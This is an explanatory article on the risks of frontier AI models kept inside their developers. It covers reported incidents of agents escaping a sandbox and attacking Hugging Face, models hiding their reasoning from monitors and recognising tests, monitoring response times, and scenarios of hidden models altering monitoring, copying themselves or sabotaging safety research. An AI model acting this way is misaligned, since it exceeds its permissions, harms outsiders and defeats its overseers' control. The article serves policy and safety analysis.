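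### Known users, full logs and a quick shutdown

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, because the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". Anthropic sells its models, so it has a commercial reason to resist the idea that withholding them is the responsible choice. But OpenAI had already made a similar point in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

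Internal use also has advantages, because a company knows who the users are, can record everything a model does for them, and can switch the model off without cutting off customers. In its account of the long-horizon model, OpenAI says that limiting access to a small group and monitoring its use allowed the company to find the problems, withdraw access and write new tests before more people depended on the model.

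The September incident supports this argument. OpenAI noticed the breach quickly, stopped the work and kept its most capable models out of training for 11 days. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a product for that long if thousands of businesses relied on it.

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against relying on known users and logs to make internal use safe. Knowing the users didn't help, because no user had asked the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI also had records of what the agents did, but logs do little to prevent an attack if nobody reads them until afterwards. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's discovery that its agents had probably carried out the attack to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

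OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, which would have left more than 30 hours to intervene before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI designed the system after learning from this attack, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

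A quick response also does more to prevent theft of the weights than to prevent harm from an agent's actions. If a thief or an agent were copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte per second and someone stopped the transfer after 18 minutes, about 1.1 gigabytes would have left, or 0.05% of the file. In the same 18 minutes, an agent that generates 50 tokens per second could write 54,000 tokens of commands and messages, which may be more than enough to break into a poorly defended company. A single action can also become irreversible almost immediately, as the posting on GitHub did.

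Logs may also become less informative. Mills' sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. These sources are anonymous, but OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors can still check a model's actions, which are harder to hide.

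### The same risks in released models

Selling a model doesn't remove the risks of using it internally, because the developer's staff normally keep using it. Release adds customers who may want to misuse the model and public-facing replicas that a thief may attack. Customers' agents normally have the customer's permissions and no access to the developer's training systems, so they threaten the weights less than internal agents do.

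OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that unauthorised actions against outsiders are a risk in both settings. It also states that the safeguards on the company's products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol was safer in customers' hands than in OpenAI's own evaluation, at least for this kind of failure. Both used the same weights, but the customers' version had more safeguards.

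Customers use the model far more than staff do, which offsets some of that difference. If finished safeguards made an incident a hundred times less likely in a customer's task than in a staff member's, and customers ran a hundred times as many tasks, both groups would cause the same number of incidents. Withholding the model from customers would then prevent half of all incidents.

Withholding a model could also make matters worse if it let the developer skip the safety work that a release would require. A company that never plans to sell a model has less reason to spend months training it to refuse dangerous requests or stay within its instructions, even though its own staff might use the model every day.

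Better training can reduce the risk in both settings. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test may understate the risk from Astra. thezvi describes the model as highly aware of when someone is evaluating it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one.

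### What the companies have changed

OpenAI's rules give it less room to neglect a model it doesn't plan to sell. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". This requirement doesn't apply to models below that level, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack.

In August, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. According to Help Net Security, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

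To copy a two-terabyte model within that hour, a thief would need to send about 556 megabytes per second. The links inside a data centre can carry that much, so the time limits protect the weights only if the company also restricts how fast data can leave. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it covers, which would be like adding 60 replicas to a platform with 300.

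OpenAI has also announced protections for the weights themselves. The GPT-6 Astra system card mentions stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. Blockport presents these as advice to other businesses, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it describes OpenAI's own practices. Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer, but it does much less against an employee or agent whose account can decrypt the file.

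After the September escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines include records that agents can't alter and a system that alerts an on-call person and automatically pauses a run before it does harm. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal deployment. They would apply while a model practises coding tasks, but not once engineers use it to write the company's code.

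OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, addresses internal deployment more directly and sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models train without a connection to the live internet, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gained access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

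Staff can also stop research work through a system OpenAI calls the Control Room. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the system halts output within 35 seconds of an order and acts on the machines that run the model, so each experiment doesn't need its own off switch. At 50 tokens per second, an agent could write about 1,750 tokens in that time. Most of the delay in an emergency would come before the order, while monitors detect the problem and someone decides what to do.

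Anthropic has delayed training and restricted some tests. InfoCom reports that the company postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. According to Exame, Anthropic also said in November that it had tightened its evaluation rules and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. The suspension directly addresses the conditions behind the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July.

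Outside testing has found new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, according to Charnock and colleagues.

OpenAI's strictest controls are hard to keep once staff want to use a model for real work. IT之家 reports that employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. A model that was cut off from the internet during training can therefore gain access to much of the company once employees start giving it tasks.

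## What outsiders can see and regulate when a model stays internal

Many rules for frontier models take effect only when a developer releases the model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report covers the model's intended uses and, for the largest developers, the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The text on the New York State Senate website defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, but doesn't count letting outsiders use it mainly to evaluate it. A developer that keeps a model internal therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it. Deployment also triggers the reporting requirement in California's SB 53, as Kwon and Casper point out.

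The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. It would enforce this by banning developers that don't comply from deploying their models outside the company. The ban would not penalize a company that never planned to release its model.

### How Washington's checks depend on release

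The federal government's early-access arrangement is voluntary, and the access period is set relative to a model's release. President Trump set out the arrangement on 2 June 2026 in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

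Developers may also ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, so the order doesn't exclude withheld models. But a company with no release planned has no date from which to count the 30 days, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement that would make the company come forward.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how late such a check could come. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to about 50 organisations. Mondaq's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* says that number rose to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. If the framework had existed in the spring and Anthropic had joined it, the government's access would have begun on 8 March at the earliest. Anthropic's staff were already using the model widely during the later stages of its development.

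The government can also act without a developer's consent. On 12 June it issued an export-control order over national security concerns, and Anthropic disabled Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all users, the Cyprus Mail reports. The government lifted the restrictions around the start of July, after Anthropic added safeguards. In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, and gave the authorities the partners' details.

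Both interventions concerned models that outsiders were already using or were about to use. Anthropic's staff must have had Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the company published the models' system card on 9 June, but the order came three days later. Officials can hardly restrict a model they don't know about, and they usually learn about one when it is released.

### What developers must report about internal use

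Two state laws and a European code do reach models inside the company.

| Rule | What developers report about internal use | Who receives it | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The summaries and incident reports |
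| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same kind of summary; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The summaries and incident reports |
| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | How a model has been used and will be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The European AI Office | The reports to the regulator |

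California already collects these reports through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) says the public can't obtain them through a public-records request. California will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. New York has a similar public-records exemption, and its office must limit access to authorised staff. Both states may share the reports with other parts of government.

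Only large frontier developers have to send summaries. New York defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and secure unreleased weights. The public may still be unable to tell from the framework whether a company is withholding any models.

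New York's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much of what could go wrong with a withheld model. The theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to report under that clause that a spy had copied its best model. The July attack on Hugging Face might not qualify either. Without deaths, injuries or damage above $1 billion, it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if the developer never releases the model.

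The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. That is about 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. New York's maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation. New York is also stricter about timing, because a developer there needs the office's agreement to report on a schedule other than every three months. In California, the developer can set any reasonable schedule itself, according to a rule quoted by Cal OES.

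It is less clear whether the European code applies to a model that only its developer uses. Charnock and colleagues quote Measure 7.1, which requires developers to describe a model's uses in a Model Report. Developers must provide this report when they place a model on the market. Recital 97, an introductory passage in the EU's AI Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the rules cover most models that a company puts to practical use internally, since staff usually connect them to tools and code.

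Yet they also write that for internal-only systems, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the developer should owe the detailed report as well, though nobody has tested this.

### Where the rules fall short

Kwon and Casper looked for weaknesses by reading four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the two state laws, the Senate bill, and the AI Act together with its code. They checked whether each covered internal use, how it dealt with models that keep changing, and what regulators could find out for themselves. Reading the text can reveal gaps in the wording, but not how strictly officials will apply the rules.

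Both state laws expect large developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Developers can therefore decide for themselves about most cases between an afternoon's experiment, which surely isn't extensive use, and a platform with 30,000 agents, which surely is.

Fixed reporting dates are also better suited to models that change in steps than to internal models, which may change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system could be far more capable, yet the company might have judged each change too small to report. The European code requires an update after a material change, such as access to more tools, but the developer decides what is material.

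Quarterly reports can also miss a release lag. If a company uses a model internally for 27 days before selling it, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-6 Astra, a quarterly report has a 30% chance of falling due in that time. Otherwise, the regulator receives the next report after customers have the model.

The hardest gap to close is that officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists. New York will require large developers to register their owners, addresses and contacts, but not to list their models. Neither New York nor California has an independent way to check the summaries it receives. Employees may be the only people who could contradict a summary. Kwon and Casper found that California protects some whistleblowers, while New York's act has no such provision.

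One proposal is for duties to begin when a company relies on a model for important work, whatever the company calls that work. Regulators would struggle to verify this from outside. A limit on the total computation a model uses for inference would be easier to check, but it might not match the risk. It would also have to be much lower than the training threshold of 10^26 operations. Generating 130 billion tokens a day with a model of 400 billion active parameters takes about 10^23 operations, so a company would need more than two and a half years to reach that threshold.

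### What could happen unseen

Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use a withheld model to automate its AI research, use the results to build a better model, and then have that model take over the research. Outsiders have followed AI progress through public releases and chip purchases. Progress from better algorithms inside one company might involve neither, so governments could have no warning that the company had pulled far ahead.

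Stix and colleagues estimate how fast this might go. If better algorithms currently let developers reach the same performance with a third of the compute each year, efficiency grows by a factor of 3^t over t years. Suppose AI researchers raise this to 9^t. The company then makes a year's ordinary progress when 9^t = 3, which is after six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but a year's progress in six months is twice the rate. Tripling it would require efficiency to grow by a factor of 27 a year, and a year's ordinary progress would then take four months.

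Either faster pace would make quarterly reports less useful. Between reports, efficiency would grow by 73% at the pace in the example and 128% if the pace actually tripled, compared with 32% at the current pace.

One danger they describe is a misaligned system that nobody notices. A model told to improve AI research might do the work well at first and earn more independence. If it got better results by avoiding a rule, training could reward it for that. It might eventually alter the monitoring software, hide copies of itself or sabotage safety research while the company saw faster progress.

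The other danger is misuse by the people who control the system. An executive and a few trusted researchers could have sole access to a system that is better than any human expert at persuasion or cyber operations. A traditional coup needs many participants, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. Stix and colleagues argue that a small group with such a system would need far fewer people, and that a government unaware of the system could not prepare.

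Nobody has documented a case of either scenario. The incidents of 2026 lend some support to the first, because models got around controls, but the published accounts don't describe a model pursuing a hidden plan over months. The assumption that software alone could put a company far ahead is also open to doubt. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found that training compute explained most of the differences in performance at the frontier, and outsiders can count the chips required for that compute.

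In an essay for OpenAI, Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of major advances in initial training as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. But he attributes OpenAI's rapid gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He can see evidence that outsiders can't, though he was also arguing for limits on development.

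### The case for secrecy

Developers have strategic and security reasons to resist disclosure. A company that reveals how it allocates its chips also reveals its research strategy, and naming a new family of models can alert rivals to a training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues add that a precise account of internal monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

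Other industries share sensitive information with regulators but control who can read it. Government inspectors at American nuclear plants work on site and can see live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans to a regulator before testing begins. Kwon and Casper cite both as evidence that regulators can check a company's work and still protect its secrets.

Customers, voters and independent researchers learn nothing from confidential reports, and an office that holds several companies' secrets becomes an attractive target for hackers. The state laws reduce that risk by requiring summaries instead of the underlying test results, but this also gives officials less to check. The duty to report might also discourage careful work, since California requires a summary of "any assessment" and a company that investigates less has less to report. The company can be fined for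 not following its published framework, which limits this incentive.

### A disclosure scheme applied to Claude Mythos Preview

Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which a developer would publish a short report and give regulators or trusted evaluators a fuller private one. The developer would update both every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The proposal sorts the reports' contents into four categories. Mythos Preview is a good test of the proposal because Anthropic withheld it until April, then announced it and said a fair amount about its internal use.

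| Category | What developers would disclose | What is public about Mythos Preview | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, relation to models on sale, share of internal inference | Detailed benchmark results and a large jump in cyber ability | How much of Anthropic's internal inference it used |
| Usage | Tasks, time spent working without human direction, share of training changes that experts review | Wide internal use late in development; staff on average four times as productive | Which tasks it did, and how closely people checked them |
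| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of misalignment tests | A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses | Whether those systems covered this model |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, responses to bad behaviour | A 24-hour period of alignment tests before wide internal use | Who used it before then, and what they couldn't use it for |

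The public knows more about the model's capabilities than about what it did inside Anthropic. The 24-hour test is the most specific safeguard in the table, but a day is short for a model that works on long tasks. In the July attack, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape from their sandbox and the breach of Hugging Face. A test designed to provoke bad behaviour can find problems faster than that, but it could still miss those that build up slowly.

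Far less is public about the next OpenAI model, which appears on Pachocki's chart. Outsiders know its approximate perplexity and OpenAI's general rules for internal models, but they can't tell from these whether OpenAI already uses the model to help train its successor.

For companies that find the full list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues pick out four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
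- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards its internal models have
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last would be especially informative about a withheld teacher model, since it would show whether people still check the work that shapes the models customers will use.

A developer could fully follow the scheme and still understate its risks. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold their published statements against them, but this threat would deter a company only if it expected someone to discover the truth.

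### Outside evaluators and common limits

Evaluators who work inside a company could check its reports against its models and logs. Some companies have begun to allow this voluntarily. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR work with the strongest models they had in-house to study the risks of internal use. Charnock and colleagues call this the first assessment of its kind to cover several companies. OpenAI's agreement with four outside evaluators goes further by allowing a team from Apollo Research to work inside the company for four months.

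Stix and most of her co-authors worked at Apollo when they wrote their warning about internal deployment, so the organisation knows what to look for. It also stands to gain from demand for such evaluations. Four months should be long enough to see at least one new flagship, since OpenAI released its last two 75 days apart. But OpenAI chose its evaluators, controls what they can access, and is not legally required to invite them back.

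Pachocki's proposal would go further because it would apply during training. In his OpenAI essay, he asks developers to agree on a limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. A successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning might be enough to lift the first limit. By the time anyone first uses stronger models, developers would also have agreed on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the safety arguments for them.

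A limit based on perplexity would apply whether or not the model was released, and however much of the research AI had done. Developers can measure perplexity at any checkpoint, so they could stop a training run before it reached the limit.

The measure would be harder to use to limit models than to compare them, because a binding limit would give companies a reason to make their models look worse. If the test text were code, a developer could train on less code, stay above the limit, and have a model that was more capable at other things. Outside evaluators would need access to the training data, or at least to several private test sets, to catch this.

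Microsoft's result on OpenAI's test set shows that two companies can compare models without exchanging weights, but the limits themselves remain a proposal.
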